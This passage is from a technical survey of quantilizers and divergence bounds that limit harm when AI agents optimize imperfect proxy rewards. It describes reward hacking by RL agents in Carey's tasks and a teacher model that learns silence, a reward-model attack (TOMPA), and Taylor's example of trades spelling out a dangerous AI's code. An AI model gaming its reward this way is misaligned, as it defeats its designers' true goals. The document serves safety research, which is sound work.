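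$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\gamma)=\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\hat\gamma)+\mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\log\frac{\hat\gamma}{\gamma}\Big]\le 2\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\hat\gamma)+\log\big(1+\chi^2(\hat\gamma\|\gamma)\big).$$

*Shifted Composition III* (2024) includes this result as a weak triangle inequality. The inequality requires the model's chi-squared divergence from people to be bounded, and this divergence is sensitive to actions the model makes far too likely.

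### What ordinary training controls

Developers usually train imitators by maximum likelihood, which aims to minimize KL(γ‖γ̂) and so mainly penalizes a model for giving too little probability to things that people do. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang et al., 2025) studies how often the true probability of an answer is at least N times the model's, and proves that maximum likelihood can make such cases rare even when the KL divergence is large. This helps best-of-n, which can't select a good answer that the model almost never produces.

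The 1/q guarantee also requires a limit on the opposite error, where the model gives an action a much higher probability than it has among people. If the model gives a small probability ε to an action people never take, KL(γ‖γ̂) can be as low as about ε, but the model's max-divergence from people is infinite.

A small KL(γ‖γ̂) still gives some protection. If people never cause an event, the model's probability of causing it is at most 1 − exp(−KL(γ‖γ̂)), which is no more than the divergence itself. A q-quantilizer therefore causes it with probability at most KL(γ‖γ̂)/q. With a divergence of 0.0001 and q = 0.01, the bound is 1%. But Chen and colleagues note that designers generally cannot estimate the divergence, because it depends on the unknown true probabilities. They can estimate the cross-entropy, which is an upper bound on the divergence, but it may be much too high because it also includes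 the natural variety in people's behaviour.

Collecting more demonstrations may not help. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) proves that, for any number of demonstrations, there is a distribution of questions for which every learner's worst-case KL divergence from the demonstrator is infinite. Some questions will be missing from the demonstrations, and any answer the learner gives to them might be one the demonstrator never gives. The max-divergence is then infinite too. The learner may still do no harm, since in the paper's construction it can answer perfectly without any demonstrations, even though it cannot match the demonstrator.

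A learned base distribution that predicts people nearly perfectly might give almost all its probability to the one action a person would take, which leaves a quantilizer little to select from. With a weaker model, much of the variety in the base distribution reflects uncertainty about what people would do, so the quantilizer may select some actions that nobody would take.

### How an optimizer can exploit the imitator's uncertainty

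Cohen and colleagues study this problem for an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about people's behaviour and gives more weight to shorter programs. Each hypothesis has a variant that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event happens, then predicts a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. If describing the event and the new policy takes Δ extra bits, the variant starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. People's behaviour before the event doesn't change this ratio, because both hypotheses predict it equally well.

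After the event, the imitator therefore still assigns a weight of at least 2^(−Δ) to nearly reward-maximizing behaviour, even if people would never act that way. A policy can switch to that behaviour at a KL divergence of at most about Δ bits from the imitator. The behaviour could be very harmful if the score leaves out something important.

Capping the density ratio would not prevent it either. No sequence of actions is more than 2^Δ times as likely under the reward-maximizing policy as under the imitator. A quantilizer that selects whole sequences with q = 2^(−Δ) would therefore have an expected score at least as high as that policy's. The error is in the base distribution, and the max-divergence bound carries it over to the quantilizer.

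More training data helps, but very slowly. It leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, so Δ has to grow. However, Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity.

Real language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators, so Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. They trained it to play a teacher, rewarded it for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies, and limited its total KL divergence from the original model. With a limit of 20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the teacher learned to say nothing, because empty replies from the student still earned a neutral reward of 0.5. With a limit of 10 nats, it did this less consistently. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one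 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real training conversations has a teacher who keeps responding with silence. They infer that the trained teacher had moved further from real behaviour than from the original model.

The experiment supports the claim that optimization can amplify simple behaviour to which the model assigns low probability. It does not test the general claim that simple programs achieve nearly maximal reward, because silence was simple for other reasons.

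### Pessimistic imitation

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about people's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If three plausible hypotheses give action A probabilities of 0.03, 0.01 and 0.002, the pessimistic imitator uses 0.002. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

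If the true distribution is among the plausible hypotheses, the pessimistic imitator is never more likely than people to take a given action, so a policy's KL divergence from people is at most its divergence from the imitator. The same idea restores the 1/q bound for a quantilizer. The agent can take the highest-scoring actions at 1/q times their pessimistic probabilities until the total reaches 1, and ask for help if the total falls short. It is then at most 1/q times as likely as people to take any given action.

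The true distribution stays in the plausible set with high probability if it was among the original hypotheses and the rule for discarding hypotheses is cautious enough. Requests for help also become rarer over time, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. But nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. An ensemble of models might approximate it. Where catastrophes are possible, though, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on an ensemble without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses. Pessimism also rules out unusual ways of achieving ordinary goals, and much of a capable agent's usefulness may come from finding them.

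Other recent methods apply pessimism to the score instead. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers in best-of-n sampling and proves that this improves results in a simplified setting. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to avoid overestimating, then optimizes against it with no KL penalty. The resulting policy performed well despite a large KL divergence from its starting point. This is evidence that a better score can make a base distribution less necessary, but it does not guarantee protection against harms that the reward model does not detect.

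## Repeated decisions and long sequences of actions

An agent that trades every minute makes thousands of decisions, and small changes to each can add up to a large change in the whole sequence. Suppose it makes T independent decisions and q-quantilizes each one. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its actions, so the density ratios multiply too:

$$w(a_1,\dots,a_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}w_t(a_t)\le\Big(\frac1q\Big)^T.$$

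If the cost can depend on the whole sequence of T decisions, the single-decision proof gives a factor of (1/q)^T, which is ten billion for ten decisions at q = 0.1. On a continuous range of actions, no smaller factor works for every cost.

The factor is much smaller if the total cost is a sum of non-negative costs, one for each decision. The 1/q bound then applies to each term separately:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_t(a_t)\Big]=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_Q[c_t]\le\frac1q\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c_t].$$

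The factor stays at 1/q no matter how many decisions the agent makes. Without this assumption, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, as MIRI acknowledged when it announced Taylor's paper.

### Two games at q = 1/8

In Taylor's example, an agent plays two games. In each, it names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility. The base distribution for each number is uniform, and q = 1/8. The agent can quantilize the pair of numbers or each number separately.

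If it quantilizes the pair, it samples from the eighth of all pairs with the highest totals. These are the pairs that add up to at least 1.5, which form a triangle with corners at (0.5, 1), (1, 0.5) and (1, 1). Each number averages 5/6 over this triangle, so the expected total is about 1.67.

If the agent quantilizes each game separately, both numbers are uniform between 0.875 and 1, and the expected total is 1.875. These pairs fill a square with base probability 1/64, so each is 64 times as likely as under γ. If all the cost comes from pairs in this square, quantilizing each game multiplies the expected cost by 64, while quantilizing the pair multiplies it by 8.

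For a fair comparison, both methods should have the same joint factor. Quantilizing each game with q = 1/√8 ≈ 0.354 lowers the joint factor to 8.

| Policy | Largest joint density ratio | Expected total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 1 | 1 |
| Quantilize the pair, q = 1/8 | 8 | 1.67 |
| Quantilize each game, q = 1/8 | 64 | 1.88 |
| Quantilize each game, q = 1/√8 | 8 | 1.65 |

Quantilizing the pair does slightly better because a high number in one game can make up for a lower one in the other. It allows 0.55 and 1, which total 1.55, but not 0.65 and 0.65, which total 1.3. Quantilizing each game separately with q = 1/√8 allows 0.65 and 0.65 but not 0.55 and 1.

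The difference grows with the number of games. With 100 games and a joint factor of 10, quantilizing each game separately requires q = 0.977, so the agent can discard only the worst 2.3% of each game's options. Its expected total is 51.1, compared with 50 for the base distribution. Quantilizing the whole sequence with q = 0.1 gives about 55.1. If the designers could assume that costs add across games, they could use q = 0.1 in every game and expect a total of 95.

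### Why assuming additive costs can be dangerous

Taylor also gives an example in which that assumption fails. An agent buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution gives each choice a probability of one half. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1. After a million minutes, it runs the resulting file as a program.

Now suppose the agent's trades spell out the source code of a dangerous AI. No single trade is more than twice as likely as under γ, so designers who assumed additive costs would conclude that the agent is at most twice as costly as random trading. But the cost comes entirely from the pattern of trades, and if the program fills the file, random trading would write it with probability 2^(−1,000,000).

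Taylor notes that quantilizing each trade independently would not lead to this outcome. The example shows only that the additive assumption does not rule out a policy that leads to it. Still, with two equally likely actions, a 0.5-quantilizer always takes the one with the higher score, so anyone who could control which trade scored higher each minute could choose the program.

Harm can also depend on a pattern in more ordinary cases. Suppose a crash can happen only if the trading agent from earlier places fake orders (action A) three days in a row. Under the base distribution, the probability that it takes A on all three of a given three days is 0.01³, or one in a million. The 0.1-quantilizer takes A ten times as often, so the probability is one in a thousand. If one day of fake orders were enough to cause a crash, the probability of at least one crash over any number of days would rise by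 a factor of at most ten.

Taylor asked whether some assumption between these extremes would permit independent quantilization but exclude the program. One candidate is that the total cost is a sum of non-negative terms, each of which depends on at most m decisions. The factor for each term, and therefore for the total, is then at most (1/q)^m, even if the agent makes millions of decisions. With q = 0.5 and m = 3, it is at most 8. But the designers would have to know that no harm depends on more than m decisions, which is difficult when they don't know what the harms are.

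### How the divergences accumulate

Rényi divergences of every order add over independent steps. *Rényi Divergence and Majorization* (2010) states this for any finite number of steps and extends it to infinite sequences for positive orders. A quantilizer with a flat density ratio therefore has a total divergence of T·log(1/q) over T independent steps, at every order.

Language models have the same problem because they write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025), on training language models to use tools, points out that if the logarithm of each token's probability ratio is between −L and L, the ratio for a sequence of T tokens can be anywhere from exp(−LT) to exp(LT). With L = 0.01 and 10,000 tokens, the upper limit is exp(100), or about 10⁴³. The paper's training method uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, which stays between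 exp(−L) and exp(L). This keeps training stable but does not limit harm, because a 10,000-token sequence with a geometric mean of exp(0.01) is still about 10⁴³ times as likely as before.

These upper limits can be far too pessimistic when the density ratio varies from step to step. For example, if buying always scores higher in Taylor's choice between buying and selling, a quantilizer with q = 1/1.1 (about 0.909) buys 55% of the time and sells 45% of the time, with density ratios of 1.1 and 0.9. After 100 trades, the largest possible ratio is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or 13,781, but only a sequence of 100 purchases reaches it. The total KL divergence is 0.50. The ratio exceeds 10 in only 4.3% of the sequences the agent produces, and exceeds 100 in about one in 90,000.

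By contrast, a flat quantilizer with the same q has a ratio of 1.1 on every action it takes, so every 100-step sequence it produces has a ratio of 1.1^100, or about 13,781.

Differential privacy has a general theorem for ratios that vary. *Privately Estimating a Gaussian* (2022) states it as *advanced composition*. If the log ratio at every step lies between −ε and ε, then for any δ > 0 and any event S,

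$$Q(S)\le e^{\varepsilon'}\gamma(S)+\delta,\qquad \varepsilon'=\varepsilon\sqrt{2T\log(1/\delta)}+T\varepsilon\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1).$$

The first term of ε′ grows with the square root of T because high and low ratios partly cancel. The second grows in proportion to T, but slowly when ε is small. The theorem still holds if later decisions depend on earlier ones. For the 100 trades, ε is 0.105, and a δ of one in a million gives a factor of about 820 instead of 13,781. The exact factor for this δ is about 113.

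The theorem does not apply to a quantilizer that discards any actions, because a discarded action has a ratio of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Even when the theorem does apply, variation in the ratio may not help much. For example, the trading agent's 0.1-quantilizer has a ratio of 10 half the time and 5 the other half. After 20 decisions, its largest joint ratio is 10²⁰, and a typical sequence still has a ratio of about 10¹⁷.

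### The hockey-stick bound

For costs with a known maximum, designers can use a bound that allows a few sequences to have very high ratios. Pick a factor M and measure how far the density ratio exceeds it, on average under γ:

$$E_M=\mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[\max(0,\,w-M)\big].$$

This is the *hockey-stick divergence*, named after the graph of max(0, w − M), which is flat up to M and then rises in a straight line. To turn it into a bound on a cost between 0 and B, split each density ratio into the part up to M and the excess:

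$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[\min(w,M)\,c\big]+\mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[\max(0,\,w-M)\,c\big]\le M\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]+B\,E_M.$$

The ratio is at most M in the first term, and the cost is at most B in the second. Liu and colleagues proved the bound for events, which is the special case where the cost is always 0 or 1.

For a given M, no smaller multiple of B works for every cost in the range. *DP-Auditorium* (2023), a paper on a software library for testing privacy guarantees, proves that the hockey-stick divergence is the maximum of E_Q[g] − M·E_γ[g] over all functions g between 0 and 1. The function that equals 1 where w exceeds M and 0 elsewhere attains this maximum.

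When M is 1, E_M is the total variation distance, as *Contraction and Statistical Inference under Privacy for Uniformly Bounded Distributions* (2026) notes, and the bound becomes the earlier one, which adds B times that distance to the mean cost. Once M reaches the largest density ratio, E_M is zero and only the max-divergence bound remains. Between these values, M is the factor the designers are willing to accept, and E_M measures the probability in excess of that factor. *Information Contraction under (ε,δ)-Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2026) describes the same trade-off in reverse with the *smooth max-divergence*, the logarithm of the smallest M for which E_M is at most a chosen δ.

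*Connect the Dots* (2022) calculates E_M for a long sequence without listing every possible sequence. It uses the distribution of the log ratio under the policy Q, which is enough because E_M is the mean of max(0, 1 − M/w) under Q. The log ratios of independent steps add up, so their distributions combine by convolution. For the 100 trades, the ratio depends only on the number of purchases.

The next table gives the results for those trades when the cost depends on the whole sequence, has a mean of 1 under γ and never exceeds 1,000.

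| M | Chance under the policy that w exceeds M | E_M | Bound on expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.384 | 385 |
| 10 | 4.3% | 0.0097 | 19.7 |
| 12.3 | 1.7% | 0.0056 | 17.9 |
| 100 | 0.001% | 0.000002 | 100 |
| 13,781 | 0 | 0 | 13,781 |

The best bound, 17.9, is the exact worst case, which occurs when the cost is 1,000 on the thousandth of γ with the highest density ratios. The max-divergence bound is useless here because it is far above the maximum cost.

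Designers who know only a policy's KL divergence can still limit E_M. *On the Stability of Spherical Hellinger-Kantorovich Flows* (2026) proves that, for M above 1,

$$E_M\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\gamma)}{\log M}.$$

The proof uses the fact that the mean of w log w − w + 1 under γ is the KL divergence. This curve is never negative and lies above its tangent at M, which has slope log M, so it is always at least log M times max(0, w − M). For the trades, the best M is about 38, which gives a bound of 176. This is looser than the earlier KL bound of 128 for costs in a known range, and both are much looser than 17.9. KL is a weighted average of hockey-stick divergences over many values of M, so it constrains any one of them only weakly.

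None of this helps a flat quantilizer. After T steps, its ratio is q^(−T) on a set of sequences with base probability q^T, and zero elsewhere. For any M up to q^(−T), E_M is therefore 1 − Mq^T. With a mean cost of k, the hockey-stick bound becomes

$$Mk+B\,(1-Mq^T)=B+M\,(k-Bq^T).$$

This bound is linear in M, so its minimum is at an endpoint. It equals the maximum cost B at M = 0 and the max-divergence bound k/q^T at M = q^(−T). A hockey-stick bound can help when only rare sequences have unusually high ratios, but every sequence a flat quantilizer produces has the same high ratio.

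### Quantilal control

So far, we have assumed that one decision does not change the situation the agent faces in the next. When it does, even additive costs can grow by a factor much larger than 1/q. Suppose a robot comes to ten junctions in a row, and people turn left at each of them half the time. A certain room can be reached only by turning left at all ten. A robot that always turns left is only twice as likely as people to turn left at each junction, but it reaches the room 1,024 times as often. If all the cost comes from being in that room, the robot's expected cost is 1,024 times theirs.

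Vanessa Kosoy's *quantilal control* deals with this by comparing how often two policies visit each state. The setting is a *Markov decision process*, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Kosoy assumes that each state has an unknown, non-negative penalty, and that the total cost is the average penalty over time, with later steps weighted less. Under a trusted reference policy σ, this average is at most k.

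Let Z_π(s) be the weighted share of time that policy π spends in state s, and let R be the known reward for each state. The value that π guarantees is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Z_\pi}[R]-k\,e^{D_\infty(Z_\pi\|Z_\sigma)}.$$

This has the same form as the guarantee for one decision, with shares of time in place of action probabilities. The factor is the largest ratio between the two policies' shares of time in any state, so it does not automatically grow with the number of steps. In the junction example, suppose the robot spends negligible time travelling and stays in whichever room it reaches. If the special room gives a reward of 1 and every other state gives 0, always turning left guarantees 1 − 1,024k. Imitating people guarantees 1/1,024 − k, so the robot should head for the special room only if k is below 1/1,024.

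There is usually no simple rule such as sampling from the top tenth, because the transition probabilities limit how the agent can divide its time among states. If the weights on later steps fall geometrically, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, but it may have to randomize, which an ordinary reward-maximizing policy never has to do.

Finding the best policy is not much harder than ordinary planning. Kosoy first gave a polynomial-time method for approximating it, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, then showed how to find it exactly with a linear program. The program's variables φ(s, a) are the shares of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. Linear constraints make these shares consistent with the transition probabilities and rule out states that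 the reference policy never visits. The program then maximizes a number V subject to one further constraint for each remaining state s:

$$V\le\sum_{s',a}R(s')\,\varphi(s',a)-\frac{k}{Z_\sigma(s)}\sum_a\varphi(s,a).$$

Each constraint covers an adversary who puts the whole penalty on a single state, as in Taylor's proof for single actions. Dividing φ(s, a) by the sum of φ over all actions in state s gives the probability of taking action a in s.

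The guarantee depends on what the designers include in the state. In Taylor's trading example, a penalty for running the program would have to depend on the contents of the file, so Kosoy's assumption about the cost holds if and only if the state includes the file. But including it produces more than 2^1,000,000 states, and an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states is then too slow to be useful.

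### Quantilizing when the reward signal is wrong

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a related problem without a human reference policy. The agent sees a reward between 0 and 1 in each state, but in some states, called corrupt, this differs from the true reward. For example, a robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. If any pattern of corruption is possible, no agent's worst-case loss can be less than half that of the worst agent. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that at most m of the N states are corrupt.

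Their simplest quantilising agent explores until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. The analysis assumes that the agent can reach every state and stay in it. It also assumes that good states are common, in the sense that for every δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states have a reward of at least δ.

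The agent then chooses among at least (1 − δ)N states, of which at most m are corrupt. Even if the corrupt states have no true reward, its expected true reward per step is at least

$$\delta\Big(1-\frac{m}{(1-\delta)N}\Big).$$

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(m/N), which guarantees a true reward of at least (1 − √(m/N))². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, this is about 0.94 out of a maximum of 1. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can get almost no true reward.

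This is closely related to the 1/q bound. The base distribution is uniform over states, and the cost is how much the observed reward overstates the true reward. Since no cost exceeds 1, the mean cost under γ is at most m/N. If observed rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the earlier formula for uniform utility gives a slightly higher guarantee, 0.955, because it uses the average reward above the threshold instead of the threshold.

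The choice of base distribution is again crucial. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent with many actions, of which one leads to a good state and all the others to a corrupt one, so common ways of randomising actions lead mostly to the corrupt state. The quantilising agent samples states instead of actions, so it picks each of the two with probability one half. This is better, but the agent still loses about half the available reward.

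Sampling from high-scoring policies has a similar problem when an agent can't stay in one state. Many policies may get their reward from the same corrupt state, so choosing among them at random may give little protection. Everitt and colleagues' general agent avoids this by assigning non-overlapping sets of states to the candidate policies. Each state in a policy's set must supply enough of that policy's observed reward, measured as the share of time the policy spends in the state multiplied by the observed reward there. The agent then picks a policy with probability proportional to the size of its set, so it favours policies that get their reward from many states.

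With S states across all the sets, the guaranteed true reward is δ(1 − m/S), where δ is now the observed reward that each policy must earn from its set. This guarantee can be weak because an agent that spends most of its time travelling between rewarding states earns little in any of them, so δ may have to be close to zero. The agent would also have to estimate the value of every policy that depends only on the current state. Everitt and colleagues present it as a theoretical construction, not a practical algorithm.

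## What experiments show

Experiments can test whether trained systems meet the conditions of the bounds, and whether limiting one divergence protects the designers' real goal better than limiting another. They can't confirm or refute the bounds themselves, which are theorems.

### Quantilizers in three simulated tasks

In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. In each, the base distribution γ came from human demonstrations, and the proxy reward left something out.

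| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Minus 1 for every time step |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time plus distance travelled |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers |

Reinforcement learning agents trained on the proxies gamed all three. The car stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent left the ball bouncing between the bumpers indefinitely. The quantilizers earned more true reward than these agents in every task.

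Imitation was harder to beat. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer clearly beat it, but quantilizers with larger q did not improve on it much. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Theory predicts nearly the opposite, because Video Pinball is the only task of the three without hidden benefits, so it is the only one where the 1/q guarantee applies.

An ideal quantilizer samples exactly from the top fraction q of γ. Carey approximated this by training neural networks to copy the best of a finite set of demonstrations. At q = 0.01, the networks had about 38 demonstrations to copy in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. A network trained on so few examples will often meet situations they don't cover, where nothing keeps its behaviour close to what people do.

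The Hopper agent departed from the definition in another way. People pushed each joint forwards, backwards or not at all. The network predicted probabilities for these three options, but the agent applied the average push under those probabilities. The result could be a push of 0.3, which no person could have made, so its density ratio is infinite whatever q is. The good result in Hopper is therefore evidence that copying high-scoring demonstrations can work, but not that the cap on the density ratio gave any protection.

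An agent that replayed a random demonstration from the top tenth would keep the factor-of-ten bound on cost, by the earlier argument about choosing among the ten best of 100 draws, but it couldn't respond to new situations.

### How reward grows with KL divergence

Experiments on language models usually compare a proxy reward, which training maximizes, with a "gold" reward that stands in for what people want. Mroueh starts from experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in which the proxy reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence for both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. The gold reward rose at first and then fell.

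The sub-Gaussian bound, μ + σ√(2·KL), also grows with the square root of the KL divergence. According to Mroueh, this growth rate reflects the tails of the reward under the base model, so a better training algorithm could not exceed the bound. A policy can fall well below it. For best-of-n, Mroueh notes a matching lower bound when rewards are positive and their upper tail is at least as heavy as a normal distribution's.

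To explain the fall in gold reward, Mroueh assumes that the proxy's overestimate grows by at least δ for each unit of KL divergence. If the policies trained on the proxy and on the gold reward have the same divergence K, the gain in gold reward is at most σ√(2K) − δK. With σ = 1 and δ = 0.5, this bound peaks at K = 2 and returns to zero at K = 8. The bound rises and falls as the observed gold reward does, but its fall comes from the assumed overestimate.

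### Heavy-tailed errors in the proxy

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is error. If X is heavy-tailed and V is light-tailed, the policies described earlier, with a very high mean reward and almost no KL divergence, have no more true utility than the base model. The proof also applies to language models because their reward depends only on the finished text, and any reweighting of finished texts can be produced by choosing tokens one at a time.

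This proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises expected true utility without limit.

Another of their theorems covers an agent that, like a quantilizer, samples from the part of γ where U is above a threshold. If the true utility V and the error X are independent, X has a sufficiently regular heavy tail, and V's tail is lighter by a large enough margin, then the agent's expected true utility returns to its value under the base distribution as the threshold rises.

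For example, let V be 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean under γ is 0.5. The next table gives the quantilizer's mean V for three kinds of independent error.

| Error X | q = 0.01 | q = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Power law (at least 1; doubling a value makes it a quarter as likely to be exceeded) | 0.55 | 0.505 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

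With the power-law error, the best choice is q = 0.625, which gives a mean V of 0.80. Harder selection mostly favors larger errors. Mean V never falls below its base average here, but only because V and X are independent.

If the error X depends on the true value V, light tails do not guarantee that selecting for a high proxy score raises V. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard normal, and X is normal with standard deviation 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every value of V, yet the highest proxy scores come from actions with V between −1 and 1, and the mean of V goes to zero as selection gets stricter.

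They then looked at the tails of the score distributions from two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal. The scores that a smaller model, based on Pythia 1.4B, gave to random strings of tokens also looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for 30,000 random strings were harder to classify.

Sampling reveals little about texts rarer than about one in 16,000, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean reward by only about 0.02. A stronger search might find worse cases. Still, the evidence suggests that these reward models have light tails, which makes the fall in gold reward in other experiments puzzling. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and true utility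 are not independent in practice.

### Rényi penalties for heavy-tailed rewards

The bound that Zhang and colleagues prove for rewards with tails like exp(−t^θ) has an explicit form. Suppose a reward r has mean μ under γ, and a scale C such that the mean of exp((|r − μ|/C)^θ) is at most 2. Then, for any order α above 1,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r]-\mu\le C\Big(2^{1/\theta}\big(D_\alpha(Q\|\gamma)+B\big)^{1/\theta}+2\Big),$$

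where B depends only on α and θ. The result also holds for an unknown cost with the same kind of tail, although designers would need to know C and θ.

The proof replaces the exponential moment in the KL argument with one that stays finite. For non-negative x and y, and a large enough constant A,

$$xy\le 2^{1/\theta}\,x\,\big(\log(x+A)\big)^{1/\theta}+\exp(y^\theta).$$

We substitute the density ratio w for x and |r − μ|/C for y, then average under γ. The last term is at most 2, and the other contains the mean, under the policy Q, of a power of log(w + A). At θ = 1/2 this is the mean of a squared logarithm, but the KL divergence bounds only the mean of the logarithm. A Rényi divergence of any order above 1 bounds both means, because it contains a power of w, which eventually outgrows every power of log w.

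KL therefore narrowly fails for these tails. The theorem does not cover power laws, which have even heavier tails. For power laws, the order of the divergence has to match the moments that exist, as in the Hölder bounds.

The new theorem's constants are too large for practical use. For a flat 0.01-quantilizer and the earlier cost that exceeds t with probability exp(−√t), the second-moment bound allows the expected cost to rise by up to 47, while the new theorem allows a rise of about 3,800. The theorem is useful because it shows that the increase is finite and how it grows with the divergence.

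Zhang and colleagues find that the best policy under a limit on D_α is the truncated power law from earlier. Extreme rewards have less influence under this policy because the density ratio grows as a power of the reward instead of exponentially. Zhang and colleagues credit the truncation for this, but truncation removes the low-scoring answers.

#### Artificially heavy tails

In the first language-model experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, with a method that compares several answers to the same prompt. The proxy reward came from an even smaller reward model, and the gold reward from a stronger one that was never used in training.

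Because the proxy's original scores had fairly light tails, the researchers raised the absolute value of each score to a power κ of 1, 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. With κ = 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. The ranking of answers stays the same, but rare high scores count for far more.

The experiments penalized the Rényi divergence from the starting model at every whole-number order from 1 (KL divergence) to 10, always with a penalty coefficient of 1. Training ran for up to 1,500 steps, with an evaluation on 128 held-out prompts every ten steps.

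With the KL penalty and κ above 1, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the model moved away from its starting point, while the gold reward rose and then collapsed. At orders 2 to 10, the gold reward typically rose and then levelled off. Zhang and colleagues present these results as plots, without a table of final rewards.

The comparison changes both the penalty's overall strength and how heavily it weights large density ratios. Rényi divergences never fall as the order rises, so with the same coefficient, a higher-order penalty is at least as strong as the KL penalty on every policy. The gold reward may have held up because the penalty was stronger overall rather than because it targeted large density ratios. Runs with a larger KL coefficient could separate these explanations, but the experiment kept the coefficient fixed.

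Zhang and colleagues also made the tails heavy in a second way, by adding random noise with a heavy upper tail to the proxy reward, and again found stable gold rewards. This check has a similar gap, because the orders they list for it are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so there is no KL run to compare with.

The reported measurements of the transformed rewards also reflect low scores more than high ones. For κ = 8 under the KL penalty, the mean of exp(−0.4r) rose from 1.80 to about 5.8 million. Because of the negative sign, very low rewards dominate this average, whereas a policy exploits the proxy by getting very high rewards.

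#### Attacks on a reward model's tokens

The second experiment left the rewards unaltered and used an attack called TOMPA, which searches for token sequences that a reward model scores highly even if they make no sense as text. Qwen3-1.7B generated the sequences, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger reward model, scored them.

Language models represent tokens as numbers, and the same number can stand for different text in different models. Zhang and colleagues passed the attacker's token numbers directly to the reward model, without the prompt, so the reward model could receive quite different text from what the attacker would normally have written. For the gold reward, they decoded the numbers into the text the reward model had received and scored it with another reward model.

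Training used 5,000 prompts, with eight answers per prompt, at orders 1, 2 and 4, and was repeated with a coefficient of 1. Under KL, the target reward kept rising with the divergence, while the gold reward rose and then fell. At orders 2 and 4, both rewards rose and then levelled off. The upper tail of the target reward was also lighter at those orders, especially at order 4.

This is better evidence that heavy tails can arise during optimization, since nobody put them there. But the gold score ignores the prompt, so it doesn't measure whether an answer was useful. The base distribution is also a poor choice, because an ordinary answer from the attacker may already be nonsense when its token numbers are passed to the reward model. Staying close to the attacker's original behaviour therefore doesn't keep the reward model on familiar text. The stronger penalties at higher orders are again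 a possible explanation.

### Chi-squared penalties and correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a penalty from a different assumption, that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of ρ > 0 under the base policy. Divide each reward's improvement over the base policy by its standard deviation under that policy, and call the results ΔU for the proxy and ΔV for the true reward. Then

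$$\Delta V\ge\frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\Delta U-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(Q\|\gamma)}\Big).$$

This is the variance bound in another form. If both rewards are scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under γ, the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain has variance 1 − ρ². In the bound, that part is the unknown cost, which can have either sign.

For the trading agent, the correlation between U and U − c is 0.88. The inequality guarantees that the 0.1-quantilizer improves U − c by at least 11.4 over imitation, and the actual improvement is 22.5. However, the correlation is as hard to check as any second moment. A record of 100 decisions has a 37% chance of omitting action A, the market sell-off, and the correlation calculated without A is 0.999.

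Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in five environments. Some penalties compared action probabilities in each state. Others compared *occupancy*, the share of time spent on each state and action, much as Kosoy's quantilal control does. The next table gives the median true reward over five training runs (higher is better).

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Gridworld | Language model |
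|---|---|---|---|---|---|
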